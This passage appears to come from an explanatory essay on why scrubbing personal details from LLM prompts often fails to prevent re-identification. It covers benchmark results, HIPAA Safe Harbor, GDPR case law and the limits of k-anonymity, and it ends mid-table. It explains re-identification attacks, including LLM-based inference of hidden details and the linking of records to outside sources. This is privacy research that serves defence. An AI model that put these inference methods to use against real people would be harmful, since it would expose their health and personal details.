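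GPT-4.1 turned each profile into a conversation with a doctor, a chatbot or a colleague, and wrote three versions that differed in how openly they stated the details. A divorced person might say "I am divorced" in the plain version, "I'm not married any more" in the oddly worded one, and "Things shifted after Amy and I split up" in the implied one. The implied versions left out the direct identifier, such as a phone number, because people don't normally hint at those.

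Twelve scrubbing tools then cleaned the texts, and GPT-4.1, now acting as the attacker, tried to infer each detail from what was left. Krčo and colleagues counted a person as re-identified if the attacker recovered the direct identifier. Otherwise, they calculated κ for the US population from the quasi-identifiers the attacker had guessed correctly, and counted the person as re-identified if κ was above 0.2. That threshold corresponds to a group of five people, the minimum size that several official guidelines set for releasing data.

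| Tool | Stated plainly | Worded oddly | Only implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scrubbing | 100% | 98% | 32% |
| Presidio | 41% | 77% | 30% |
| Azure | 22% | 33% | 21% |
| GPT-4.1 with a scrubbing prompt | 26% | 58% | 19% |
| Average of all twelve tools | 44% | 69% | 28% |

On the plainly worded texts, the tools usually removed the direct identifier, and most of the remaining risk came from the quasi-identifiers. The tools often hid dates of birth and sometimes states and race, but they rarely hid any other detail in more than a fifth of the profiles. When a speaker in one text described their job as "a gaming services worker", Azure masked "worker" but left "gaming services".

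More direct identifiers got past the scrubbers when they were worded oddly. Scrubbadub, another of the tools, missed an email address read out as "at g mail dot com", Azure missed a name that the speaker had spelled out letter by letter, and GPT-4.1 missed a phone number given in words. Language models did better than NER tools overall, but the GPT-4.1 scrubber's failure rate still rose from 26% to 58%.

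Scrubbing made little difference to the implied details, with an average of 28% for scrubbed texts and 32% for untouched ones. Both figures are low mainly because the attacker often failed to infer the details even from unmasked texts. A stronger model would probably infer more, and scrubbing would do little to prevent this.

Azure scored best on the explicit texts, partly because it masked so much. In a sample transcript it replaced the speaker labels and ordinary words such as "school", "friends" and "program". It also masked parts of words. "None for me" became "N*** for me", apparently because the tool treated "one" as a number, and it masked the "now" in "know". A model asked to help with such a text would have to guess at much of it. GPT-4.1 removed identifying passages more precisely and left more of the text intact, but used more computation.

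The scrubbing prompt for GPT-4.1, taken from Anthropic's prompt library, asked the model to remove personally identifying information and mentioned names, phone numbers and addresses. Krčo and colleagues also tried a version that listed all fifteen kinds of detail in the benchmark. On 50 of the profiles, this version cut re-identification from 30% to 14% for plain wording and from 56% to 42% for odd wording. A scrubber's instructions therefore matter a great deal, but someone setting up a real one cannot know in advance which details will single out each user. A method that rewrites the text repeatedly did better still, but only when given a list of the details to hide.

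People were easier to re-identify from longer conversations. Krčo and colleagues tested four of the tools on texts with no direct identifiers and three, five or nine quasi-identifiers. The re-identification rate rose with the number of quasi-identifiers for every tool, reaching 60% for Presidio with nine plainly stated ones. When the nine were oddly worded, the rate was above 60% for all four tools. Language also mattered, at least for Presidio, whose rate on plainly worded texts was 48% in English, 88% in Spanish and 86% in Chinese.

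These percentages do not show how often scrubbing fails for ordinary users. Krčo and colleagues deliberately picked people who were almost unique, and more than half of the profiles included a full date of birth, which Dana never mentioned. Some of the texts are also odd, such as one in which a patient born in November 2025 talks about homework and staying up late to play games. And with the threshold of 0.2, a one-in-four guess counts as a success, the same as a recovered social security number. The benchmark is more useful for comparing tools and for showing that removing most direct identifiers can still leave people exposed.

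### Small tests and large populations

Most tests of re-identification use a few hundred or a few thousand people, whereas Dana's prompt could have come from any of hundreds of millions. Attacks tend to become less accurate as the group grows, because more people resemble the target, so small tests can overstate the risk. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025) model this decline in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*. Their model uses κ, averaged over everyone in the group, at several small group sizes to forecast it at larger ones. For example, if an attack is right 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000, the forecast for 10,000 is about 21%.

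The model has two parameters. One is entropy, the average amount of information the details carry. The other describes how unevenly that information is spread, for instance whether many people have very rare combinations. With 40 bits of entropy, the model's κ for the whole world ranges from 99% to 45% depending on the second parameter. A popular rule of thumb that 33 bits are enough to single out anyone on Earth, because 2^33 is about 8.6 billion, uses entropy alone and holds only if every combination is equally common.

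Two techniques that perform about equally well in a small test can therefore perform very differently in a large population. Rocher and colleagues compared a deep-learning method that recognises authors by their writing style with a face recognition system. Both did well among 100 people. The writing-style method, which its developers had tested on 500 authors, lost accuracy quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people, and across a whole country might work only for a few people with very distinctive styles. Face recognition was forecast to correctly identify 62% of the world's 7.5 billion people from a single photograph. Forecasts for groups ten times larger than the test group were off by about 5 percentage points for exact matching on details like Dana's, and by about 10 for machine-learning methods such as these two. The writing-style result applies to one older method, and newer language models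 may identify authors more accurately in large groups.

A small test can also understate the risk. If κ averages 5% over a large population, a few people may still be identifiable with near certainty, and the average doesn't show who they are. Dana could easily be one of them because of her rare job. The WildChat experiment by Xin and colleagues, whose attacker only had to find the right conversation within one dataset, could also overstate or understate the risk.

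### From unique to found

Even if Dana is the only woman in the country who fits her prompt, a reader who knows nothing else about her has only a description. Sweeney wrote in 2000 that knowing that only one person has certain characteristics is "not exactly the same" as identifying that person. To identify Dana, an attacker also needs auxiliary information that contains the same details next to a name. The attacker in *RAT-Bench* didn't have to find any, because Krčo and colleagues calculated the probability that a match would be correct as if someone had a list of every American with all nine attributes filled in.

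No such list is public, and critics of the Weld case have emphasized this. The epidemiologist Daniel Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, questioned how far the case supports general claims about the risk in health data. According to Praxagora's *Assessing the real risks of re-identifying patient data*, the argument is that lists such as voter rolls are almost always incomplete, usually missing about 30% of people in the area. Even if only one person on the list fits a record, the record may belong to someone who isn't on it.

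Suppose an attacker has a list of people's job, sex, age and date of divorce, but 30% of people are missing from it at random. The share of targets they correctly identify falls from 85% with a complete list to about 62%, mostly because the target may be missing. But if exactly one woman on the list fits Dana's prompt, she is Dana about 91% of the time. The gaps therefore protect people on the list much less than people missing from it.

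Members of Sweeney's lab also tested this on real people. They matched public profiles from the Personal Genome Project, whose volunteers share health and genetic data, with voter lists and other public records. Data Privacy Lab's *How unique am I?* reports that 84% to 97% of the names they came up with were correct. This figure is attacker precision, so it does not include the profiles for which they found no name.

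The auxiliary information about Dana is scattered. The vet register and the practice websites would not give her age or her divorce, so a stranger would need to collect those details for 1,360 women, or at least for enough of them to rule out the others, which is a lot of work for one prompt.

People who already know Dana would not have to do any of it. Sweeney gives the example of a hospital janitor who remembers one patient, a stockbroker, for giving good investing tips. That memory is also auxiliary information, and no scrubber has access to it. An acquaintance also has far fewer than 340 million people to consider. A colleague who knows 200 vets probably knows only one 47-year-old woman with her own large-animal practice, and would recognise Dana even if the scrubber had deleted the mention of her divorce.

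## The Safe Harbor list and the legal tests of anonymity

In the US, section 164.514 of the Privacy Rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA) offers two ways to de-identify a patient's record. Safe Harbor requires the holder to remove a fixed list of details, while expert determination requires a specialist to judge that the risk of identification is very small. Once a record meets either standard, the Privacy Rule no longer restricts its use. Researchers sometimes use Safe Harbor as a benchmark for data that HIPAA doesn't cover, and many scrubbers for medical text try to remove the details on its list.

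### Eighteen kinds of identifier

Safe Harbor has two conditions. First, the holder has to remove eighteen kinds of identifier, whether they belong to the patient or to the patient's relatives, employers or household members:

- names
- places smaller than a state, including counties and ZIP codes, although the first three ZIP digits may stay if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover
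- all parts of a date except the year, and ages over 89
- telephone numbers, fax numbers, email addresses, web addresses and IP addresses
- social security, medical record, health plan, account and licence numbers
- vehicle identifiers, device identifiers, biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code

Second, the holder must have no actual knowledge that someone could identify the patient from what is left. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces the rule, interprets this as "clear and direct knowledge". A hospital would have such knowledge if it knew that a record gave the patient's occupation as former president of the state university, or that newspapers had covered a patient who gave birth to an unusually large number of babies at once. Having read research on re-identification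 does not count. HHS does not expect a hospital to presume that every recipient has researchers' skills, because it intended Safe Harbor to be a simple method.

The same conditions apply to free text. A listed identifier must be removed wherever it appears, as long as it is recognisable as one. In one of HHS's examples, a hospital must delete a remark that the patient is executive vice president of the state university. In another, it may keep "Newark, NJ" standing alone in an intake note, because it could refer to the patient's home, an earlier doctor or the site of a car accident. An NER scrubber would probably mask it. HHS acknowledges that a doctor's account of a patient's history and lifestyle may give enough context to identify the patient, but whether the hospital has to remove that context depends on the actual-knowledge condition.

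### Dana's text under the list

HIPAA applies to health care providers, insurers, the clearinghouses that process their data, and companies that handle patient data for them, so it would not cover the prompt that Dana typed herself. Suppose instead that her clinic has the same text in an intake note and wants to send it to a hosted LLM.

| Words in the note | Under Safe Harbor |
|---|---|
| Dana Whitlow | Remove, as a name |
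| Marlow County | Remove, as a place smaller than a state |
| Last spring | Change to the year |
| 47 years old | Keep, because only ages over 89 are on the list |
| A woman | Keep |
| Owner of a large-animal veterinary practice | Keep, unless it identifies her by itself or the clinic knows that it could |
| Divorce, alcohol treatment, letter from the state board | Keep |

The date rule removes more here than the scrubber did, because HHS allows nothing more specific than the year of an event. "Last spring" would become "last year". If women like Dana divorce equally often in every season, four times as many would fit the description, and κ, the chance that a match is correct, would fall from 0.85 to 0.55. But the clinic may still name Dana's state under the list. If the other 34 women of her age and job were spread evenly over the fifty states, adding the state would raise κ to about 0.99.

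Two provisions might still require the clinic to remove Dana's job. The last item on the list covers unique characteristics, and HHS's example is a patient who is the current president of a state university. By the earlier assumptions, about 3,400 Americans own a large-animal practice, so her job is not unique. Only the combination of job, sex, age and divorce singles her out, and the second provision would make the clinic remove part of it only if the clinic actually knew that. A clinic that scrubs its notes automatically and never reads the results is unlikely to find out.

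Some researchers already rely on the list for prompts. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) audited gender bias in language models that sort emergency patients by urgency. The researchers sent hosted models the ages, races, vital signs, medicines and complaints of real patients under invented names. They wrote that this introduced "no re-identification risk" because the text contained no HIPAA identifiers. The risk may well have been low, since few people could look up a stranger's vital signs, but HHS says that both of its de-identification methods leave a risk that is very small but not zero.

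Clinics also have to find the listed identifiers first, which is harder in notes than in tables. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a detector that found only 39% of the names in a collection of nursing notes after training on a different collection, while dictionary-based tools found 97%. The paper also notes that data agreements and hospital policies often forbid sending notes to hosted models at all.

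### Expert determination

Under the alternative to the list, a person with suitable statistical knowledge must determine that an anticipated recipient has only a very small chance of identifying anyone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the analysis. HHS sets no number for "very small". It suggests that experts consider how stable a detail is, whether it also appears somewhere next to a name, and how well it distinguishes people. A birth date is riskier than a blood glucose reading, which changes from day to day and which outsiders rarely see.

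Re-identification risk also varies by state. HHS notes that a copy of the voter register is free in North Carolina but costs more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so the same file may be riskier in North Carolina. Because technology and public data change, some experts put a time limit on their certificates.

In principle, this route suits Dana's note much better than the list, because an expert would have to consider her job, age and divorce together and treat the model provider as the anticipated recipient. But experts normally study a dataset before its release, whereas prompts arrive one at a time, so the expert would have to certify the scrubber in advance, without knowing what people will type.

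*Conformal Privacy Auditing* (2026) describes a way to check narratives one by one. A language model extracts clues from each de-identified summary and ranks the people in a candidate database, and the audit returns a shortlist that contains the true patient with a chosen level of confidence. If the shortlist has only three names, the hospital can withhold the summary or redact more. The paper compares this to the practice of Ontario's privacy commissioner, who uses a risk threshold of 0.09, or about one chance in eleven. Dana's note would have a κ of 0.55 under Safe Harbor, six times that threshold. The shortlist also depends on the database the auditor supplies, and an attacker with better sources could shorten it.

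### The case that the list works

Defenders of Safe Harbor point out that people have rarely re-identified data that complies with it. In *Evaluating re-identification risks with respect to the HIPAA privacy rule* (2010), Benitez and Malin estimated the risk for every US state from census tables. They assumed that a file gave each patient's year of birth, sex and race, and that an attacker knew the name and the same details of everyone in the state. Between 0.01% and 0.25% of residents would be unique, depending on the state. Researchers who sign a data use agreement can get a more detailed file, called a limited dataset, which may include county and full date of birth. In that file, 10% to 60% of residents would be unique.

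Benitez and Malin then replaced the all-knowing attacker with one who uses the state's voter list. Ohio's list gave only county and year of birth, so the share of Ohioans who were unique fell from 18.7% to 0.002%, even for the limited dataset. For Safe Harbor files, the estimated price per correct match ranged from $0 in North Carolina, where the voter list is free and could yield about 1,431 matches, to $17,000 in West Virginia. Benitez and Malin recommended that organisations estimate the risk locally before sharing data.

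HHS also commissioned a test on real records, in which Kwok and Lafky compared 15,000 hospital admissions, de-identified under Safe Harbor, with a marketing file of 30,000 records. According to *Evaluating the re-identification risk of a clinical study report*, they suspected 20 matches, of which 2 were correct. They had therefore re-identified 0.013% of the admissions, and 10% of their suspected matches were right.

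*A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) covers this test and thirteen other published attacks that identified real people. On average the attackers re-identified 26% of records, and 34% in the attacks on health data. But only two of the fourteen attacks targeted data de-identified to an existing standard, and of those two, only Kwok and Lafky's involved health records. The hospital file in the Weld case, for example, contained full birth dates and five-digit ZIP codes, both of which Safe Harbor forbids.

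El Emam and colleagues cautioned that most of the attacks were small and that the confidence interval for health data ran from 0% to 74%. They also calculated that a plausible number of unpublished attacks could have shifted the average either way. They concluded that the evidence was too limited to judge how well de-identification works, and advised data holders to keep using current standards, backed by contracts that prohibit re-identification.

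Barth-Jones (2020), who doubted how much the Weld case proves, points out that exact matching puts a record at definite risk only if it is unique both in the released file and in the population. Praxagora reports that searching commercial databases could raise the cost of identifying one person to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that Barth-Jones thinks a malicious snoop would do better to hire a private detective. In Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, the HHS official Deven McGraw says that the standard was meant to leave no reasonable likelihood of re-identification, not to bring the risk to zero.

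### Attacks with more details

Sweeney's later experiments challenge both the low rates and the high costs. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues used data from a study of indoor pollution in 50 Californian homes. HIPAA did not cover the study, but the researchers wanted to know whether redacting the data to the Safe Harbor standard would make it safe to publish. One team tried to identify people in the redacted data, while another kept the real names and checked the first team's guesses.

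Besides demographics, the data described each house's rooms and year of construction. For Atchison Village, a neighbourhood in the study, the attackers bought the county's property tax register for $35. It listed owners' names alongside the number of bedrooms and baths and the year each house was built. The attackers could also look up residents through a data broker, a company that sells personal details, typically for $13 to $99 a month. When the data included exact birth years, which Safe Harbor permits, they correctly named 8 of the 32 participants in Atchison Village, or 25%.

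When the scorers' data gave birth years only in ranges of 10 or 20 years, the attackers correctly named 1 of the 32, and nobody in the other two communities. The experiment was small and concerned a neighbourhood where most residents owned their homes, so it is a weak basis for estimating the risk in hospital files generally. It does show how much the result depends on which details are in the data, because Kwok and Lafky had used only demographic fields.

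News stories are another easily obtained source of auxiliary information. In *Only You, Your Doctor, and Many Others May Know*, Sweeney searched Washington State's anonymised records for people whose hospital visits in the state had been reported in newspapers. The reports led to the matching record 43% of the time, and the state then tightened its rules. *Risks to Patient Privacy* repeated the exercise in Maine and Vermont and found unique matches for 28.3% and 34% of cases. In the paper's example, someone who uses news of a crash to find the record of a motorcyclist with a broken arm may also find codes for alcohol use, illegal drugs or diabetes.

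After the researchers redacted Maine's data to Safe Harbor, the share of unique matches dropped to 3.2%, so the list removed most of the risk in this test too. The 3.2% is a share of people whose hospital visit had made the news, while Kwok and Lafky's 0.013% is a share of all patients in the file, so the two figures are not directly comparable. A patient's own risk depends heavily on what others can already read about them.

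One extra column can change the re-identification risk. Hospitals sometimes label each record with a token, a code computed from personal details, so that two organisations can match patients without exchanging names. *Re-identification risk for common privacy preserving patient matching strategies* combined six kinds of token with sex, year of birth and three-digit ZIP code for 25 million people on voter lists. An attacker could uniquely re-identify 2% of people or fewer with five of the token types, but 45% with the sixth.

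### Few columns, one register

The dispute over Safe Harbor is partly about what counts as successful de-identification. In 2010 the law professor Paul Ohm used the Weld case and others to argue that data can be useful or perfectly anonymous, but never both. El Emam and colleagues answered with average re-identification rates across whole files. Computer scientists on Ohm's side care more about whether a method can resist an adversary who sets out to identify people, which an average rate doesn't measure.

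The averages are also low because the tables have few columns. Benitez and Malin's file had about 100 years of birth, two sexes and seven census categories of race, or about 1,400 combinations. Ohio has more than 11 million residents, so on average about 8,000 share each combination. By contrast, only 34 other people in the country shared Dana's job, sex and age. A few more ordinary facts can therefore undo the protection that the tests measured, and people who ask for advice tend to include such facts.

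The tests also limited the attacker to one register. Kwok and Lafky's marketing file could identify people only through the details it recorded. HHS's advice to experts rests on a similar assumption, that clinical details are fairly safe because few people can look them up by name. That is reasonable for blood pressure, but Dana's note describes her work and her marriage. Practice websites, court records and local newspapers publish such facts alongside people's names, and an attacker can use a different source for each fact. An agent that searches the web could do this automatically.

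Of the fourteen attacks, the one on AOL's search queries is the best precedent for prompts, because people had typed the queries freely. El Emam and colleagues exclude it from the evidence against proper de-identification, since AOL had replaced users' names with pseudonyms but left the queries untouched. Journalists identified one woman who had searched for her own town and her own name. A modern scrubber would catch much of that, but it would help less against another of the attacks, in which researchers identified 60% of the users who had mentioned at least eight films, because film titles are not on the Safe Harbor list.

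### Identifiability in Europe

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person and has no list of identifiers to remove. Whether someone is identifiable depends on all the means that the holder or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify them, given the cost, time and technology available. The GDPR's preamble lists singling a person out as one such means. Dana's age, job and divorce would count, since together they probably fit only one woman, and so would any improvement in search tools.

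UK law uses much the same definition. To apply it, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's privacy regulator, recommends imagining a motivated intruder who has no prior knowledge of the individual but wants to identify them. The intruder is reasonably competent and can use the internet, libraries and public records or ask around. The regulator does not assume the intruder has specialist hacking skills or would commit burglary. Chatbots that can search the web are now ordinary consumer products, so a realistic intruder would presumably use one. For a prompt, this test is much stricter than Safe Harbor, because the tester has to try to find the author instead of checking off items on a list.

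A motivated intruder is a stranger, but whether a text identifies someone can depend on who receives it. The EU's Court of Justice ruled on this in September 2025. After the failure of the Spanish bank Banco Popular, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board (SRB) invited shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte, replacing each commenter's identity with a code that only the SRB could connect to a person. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, found against the SRB. A lower court annulled that decision, and the EDPS appealed.

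The Court of Justice of the EU held in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) that a personal opinion always relates to the person who holds it, but that whether coded data is personal data for a recipient depends on whether that recipient can identify the person who wrote it. The court also held that the Single Resolution Board's duty to tell people who would receive their comments must be judged from the Board's own position when it collected them, regardless of whether Deloitte could later identify the commenters. It set aside the lower court's judgment and sent the case back.

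The full judgment, reproduced in the legal database Lexploria, treats such data as anonymous in the recipient's hands only if the recipient can neither undo the coding nor identify the person by other means, such as cross-checking with other information. The judges referred to an earlier case in which they had examined whether readers could use the internet to identify the subject of an EU press release that named nobody. Identification is not reasonably likely if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, money and labour.

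A company that scrubs prompts and keeps the table of placeholders is in the SRB's position, and the prompts remain personal data for it. The provider, like Deloitte, never sees the table, so it meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet with a prompt like Dana's. If she uses an account in her own name, the provider already knows who she is. If her clinic sends the text through a company account, the provider would have to identify her from the details, and might argue that investigating 1,360 female practice owners would take a disproportionate effort. That argument weakens as searching takes less effort.

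Under HIPAA, by contrast, the Privacy Rule stops protecting the note once the clinic has removed the listed identifiers and has no actual knowledge of a remaining risk, even if the provider has the means to identify Dana. HHS does not require a contract that forbids the provider from trying to do so.

The EU may still change its definition of personal data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws to cut companies' compliance costs. The draft would have written into the GDPR that information is not personal for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could.

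The member states did not accept this. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced their common position on 21 October 2026. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, the replacement of identities with codes. The Council has yet to negotiate the final text with the European Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS.

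The choice of wording would matter most when a provider passes prompts on. Under the 2025 judgment, if a provider that cannot identify Dana sends her scrubbed prompt to a plugin operator that can, the prompt counts as personal data for that transfer and for whatever the operator does with it. Under the Commission's draft, the provider could have argued that it never held personal data.

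## k-anonymity and why it fails on text

k-anonymity sets a minimum number of people who must fit a record before it counts as anonymous, which neither Safe Harbor nor the GDPR does. Pierangela Samarati and Latanya Sweeney developed the idea in the late 1990s, and Sweeney defined it formally in *k-Anonymity* (2002). A table is k-anonymous if every combination of quasi-identifiers in it appears in at least k rows. Anyone who uses those columns to match a person in the table with an outside register will find at least k rows that fit and cannot tell which is the right one.

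### Grouping seven rows

Suppose Dana's clinic wants to share seven patient records and has deleted the names. Age, sex and county are the quasi-identifiers, and the patients want to keep their conditions private.

| Row | Age | Sex | County | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Dana) | 47 | Woman | Marlow | Alcohol dependence |
| 2 | 42 | Woman | Marlow | Alcohol dependence |
| 3 | 45 | Man | Marlow | Diabetes |
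| 4 | 49 | Man | Marlow | Heart disease |
| 5 | 33 | Woman | Ashby | Asthma |
| 6 | 38 | Woman | Pell | Depression |
| 7 | 81 | Man | Pell | Pneumonia |

No two rows share all three quasi-identifiers, so k is 1. The clinic can raise k by generalising values (replacing them with broader ones) and suppressing them (deleting them). Turning ages into decades makes row 1 match row 2 and row 3 match row 4. Rows 5 and 6 still differ in county, so the clinic merges Ashby and Pell. Row 7 has the only person in their eighties, so the clinic suppresses that row.

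| Rows | Age | Sex | County | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 40–49 | Woman | Marlow | Alcohol dependence, alcohol dependence |
| 3 and 4 | 40–49 | Man | Marlow | Diabetes, heart disease |
| 5 and 6 | 30–39 | Woman | Ashby or Pell | Asthma, depression |

The table is now 2-anonymous. The clinic could have kept row 7 by widening the men's group to "40–89, Marlow or Pell", but that would have made two other rows less precise.

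### Groups that share a secret

A neighbour who knows that Dana is in the file can narrow her down to two rows, and both list alcohol dependence. k-anonymity does not prevent this kind of attribute disclosure, which Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues call a homogeneity attack in *ℓ-Diversity*. Sweeney's eleven-row example of k-anonymity is vulnerable to it, because in two of its five groups, every patient has the same medical problem.

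Machanavajjhala and colleagues estimated how often everyone in a group would have the same condition by chance. If each of 60,000 records lists one of three equally common conditions and the publisher puts the records into groups of five, this will happen in about 1 group in 81, exposing the conditions of about 740 people.

They also describe a background-knowledge attack, in which the attacker rules out some of the conditions in a group. In the clinic's table, a colleague who knows that the woman in row 6 doesn't have asthma can conclude that she has depression.

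The proposed remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to contain a variety of sensitive values. The simplest version requires at least ℓ different ones. The clinic could merge all four Marlow rows into "40–49, either sex", a group with three conditions. The neighbour would then put Dana's chance of alcohol dependence at one half, but would be certain of it if they knew that she had neither diabetes nor heart disease. The clinic also has to know which column is sensitive and which ones help to identify people. The divorce in Dana's prompt would belong in both categories.

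### Too many columns

Records are easy to group by three columns. If the clinic added occupation, it would have to generalize "owns a large-animal practice" to something like "self-employed" before Dana's record matched anyone else's, and each further column makes matching harder. *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Aggarwal, 2005) calculates how quickly the difficulty grows.

Aggarwal's calculation is generous to the publisher. It cuts each attribute into just two halves, such as above or below the median age, and treats the attributes as independent. A given combination of d halves then fits a random person with probability x = (1/2)^d. Among N people, the chance that a combination fitting at least one person also fits a second is

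1 − N·x·(1 − x)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − x)^N)

| Attributes, each cut in half | 300 million people | 6 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 99.9% | nearly 100% |
| 30 | 13% | 98% |
| 35 | 0.4% | 8% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 0.3% |

Even if a table held everyone on Earth, with 35 very coarse facts per person, most of the combinations that occur would belong to only one person. Cleverer grouping does not solve this, because as the number of attributes grows, a record's nearest neighbour becomes almost as far away as its most distant one. Merging the two closest records then destroys nearly as much information as merging two at random.

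Correlations between attributes in real data make k-anonymity easier to achieve, but only up to a point. In Aggarwal's experiments with 10,000 artificial records that fell into clusters, almost none were 2-anonymous once the table had more than 45 attributes. The results were worse for simulated shopping baskets, where 2-anonymity dropped sharply when an attacker could know about 15 to 20 products, even after Aggarwal added random false buyers to each product until half of all customers seemed to have bought it.

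*Robust De-anonymization of Large Sparse Datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2008) demonstrated this problem with real people's film ratings. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered a $1 million prize for better film recommendations. To help contestants, it published about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names. Each film is in effect a column, and each subscriber rated only a tiny fraction of the films.

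Narayanan and Shmatikov assumed an attacker who knows a few films that someone rated, with approximate ratings and dates. Their program compares these with every record, giving more weight to films that few people have rated. It accepts the best match only if its score exceeds the second best by at least 1.5 standard deviations of all the match scores. With eight ratings, two of which could be completely wrong, and dates up to 14 days off, the attacker could single out 99% of records. Two ratings with dates accurate to three days were enough for 68%. For the other 32%, the attacker still needed about 3 bits of information, equivalent to roughly eight equally likely candidates.

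Netflix had told contestants that even someone who knew all their own ratings "probably couldn't identify them reliably in the data", because it had published only a sample and had altered some of it. The sample covered about an eighth of subscribers, so a matching record might have belonged to someone with similar ratings while the target's own record had been left out. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested for this error by deleting the target's record and running their program again, and it usually reported no match. They also used public reviews on the Internet Movie Database to find the Netflix records of known users, which revealed their apparent political preferences. Researchers have since rerun the attack with language models.

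k-anonymity does not stop the attack because no fixed set of films serves as the quasi-identifiers. A popular film does little to identify anyone, and an obscure one helps identify only the few people who rated it. Each subscriber is exposed by a different handful of films, so Netflix could not have picked out a few risky columns to generalise.

### Why text is worse

Sweeney's model assumes that the data holder can tell which attributes also appear in outside sources, and she acknowledges that the release will be less anonymous than intended if the holder gets this wrong. This is harder with prompts than with the Netflix data, which at least had columns, because any phrase in a prompt might be such an attribute. "The state board has written to me" identifies Dana to a clerk at the board but not to most other readers. If she had mentioned that she took over the practice from her father, that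 might have identified her to many people in her county.

k-anonymity counts matching rows in a released table, but a scrubber on a user's laptop has only one prompt, the equivalent of a single row. However much it generalises the text, k stays at 1. The provider could group the prompt with other people's, but only after receiving the details the user wanted to hide.

k-anonymity works better on text when one organisation holds many people's documents. *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling* (2025) describes a way to train a model on hospital reports so that it never predicts a word found in only one patient's reports. This resembles k-anonymity with k = 2, and the hospital can choose a higher k. But the method checks each word separately, and two words that each occur in many patients' reports may occur together in only one patient's.

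For a single prompt, the useful count is the number of people in the outside world who fit its details. Sweeney also considered this approach, called k-map, which requires each released record to match at least k people in the population. She wrote that checking this directly could be "an extremely difficult task" for the data holder, so she enforced k on the released table instead. The κ calculation for Dana needed the same population count and relied on assumed rates for her job, age and divorce.

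k-anonymity can also fail when one person writes several prompts. Sweeney showed that two tables made from the same records can each be 2-anonymous and still expose people when joined. In her example, one table blurs race and ZIP code, the other blurs birth date and sex, and the medical problem, left intact in both, links the rows. Dana could accidentally expose herself the same way. On Monday she might describe herself as a woman in her forties who owns a large-animal practice, and on Thursday as a 47-year-old businesswoman in Marlow County. If both prompts mention the board's letter and her divorce, a reader can guess that the same person wrote them and combine the precise details from each. Sweeney's solution is to base each new release on the previous one, so a scrubber would have to keep a record of how it blurred every earlier prompt.

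### Versions for documents

Researchers have tried to define a k for documents in several ways. Chakaravarthy and colleagues proposed K-safety in 2008. It starts from a database of people or things to protect, each with a list of associated terms. A document is safe if the terms it shares with any one entry also fit at least K others. To apply it to Dana, someone would need a database of vets that listed their ages and divorces.

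With t-plausibility, a program replaces words with broader ones from a dictionary of concepts until at least t different original texts could have produced the result. "Large-animal veterinary practice" might become "small business", which could stand for hundreds of trades. But a hundred possible texts may describe fewer than a hundred possible people. C-sanitise, by Sánchez and Batet, removes or generalises terms that reveal too much about the things a user lists for protection, judging by how often the words appear together on the web. The user has to know what to protect in advance, and web counts measure how people write, so they are a poor guide to facts such as how many vets are divorced.

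Lison and colleagues reviewed the field in 2021 and found two lines of work with little contact between them. Language researchers trained detectors on fixed categories of identifier but had no measure of the remaining risk. Privacy researchers had such measures but tended to treat a document as a loose collection of terms. Some of the reviewers then helped build the Text Anonymization Benchmark from 1,268 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In each judgment, annotators marked the phrases that could identify a particular person and labelled them as direct identifiers or quasi-identifiers. The benchmark measures a scrubber's recall separately for each type, so good results on names can't hide poor results on dates and jobs. It still doesn't provide a k, because the annotators judged which phrases a scrubber should mask but did not count how many people fit the remaining details.

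### Asking a model to count

A language model can roughly estimate how many people fit a description, because its training text contains a lot of information about how common jobs, towns and illnesses are. *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder* (Grötzner and Tippe, 2026) uses such estimates in a prompt gateway, a program between the user and the hosted LLM that rewrites each prompt until a model estimates that at least five people or organisations fit it. As in *RAT-Bench*, the threshold of five is the usual official minimum, and the assumed attacker is the UK regulator's motivated intruder.

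The model receives a codebook, a set of written rules based on the GDPR's definitions of personal data and on German trade secret law. It works through four steps:

1. Delete sensitive details that the request doesn't need.
2. Replace names and confidential terms with consistent inventions, so that "Project Titan" becomes "Project Atlas".
3. Generalise what remains, so that "University of Oxford" becomes "a leading UK university".
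4. Redact anything that still leaves fewer than five candidates.

It then rereads the whole text in case the remaining details identify someone in combination, and aims to change as little as possible. With Dana's county masked and the rates assumed earlier, changing "47" to "in her forties" and "last spring" to "last year" raises the expected number of other women who fit from 0.34 to about 14. Her treatment for alcohol dependence would stay in the prompt, because Grötzner and Tippe deliberately accept attribute disclosure as long as the reader can't connect the attribute to a person.

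The gateway test used 127 prompts: 75 ordinary prompts from public collections, 25 synthetic prompts full of invented personal data and trade secrets, and 27 stress-test prompts with long, detailed stories. The results separate details that are sensitive by themselves, such as a staff number, from those that are sensitive only in context.

| What the prompts contained | Cases | Removed by the gateway | Removed by Presidio |
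|---|---|---|---|
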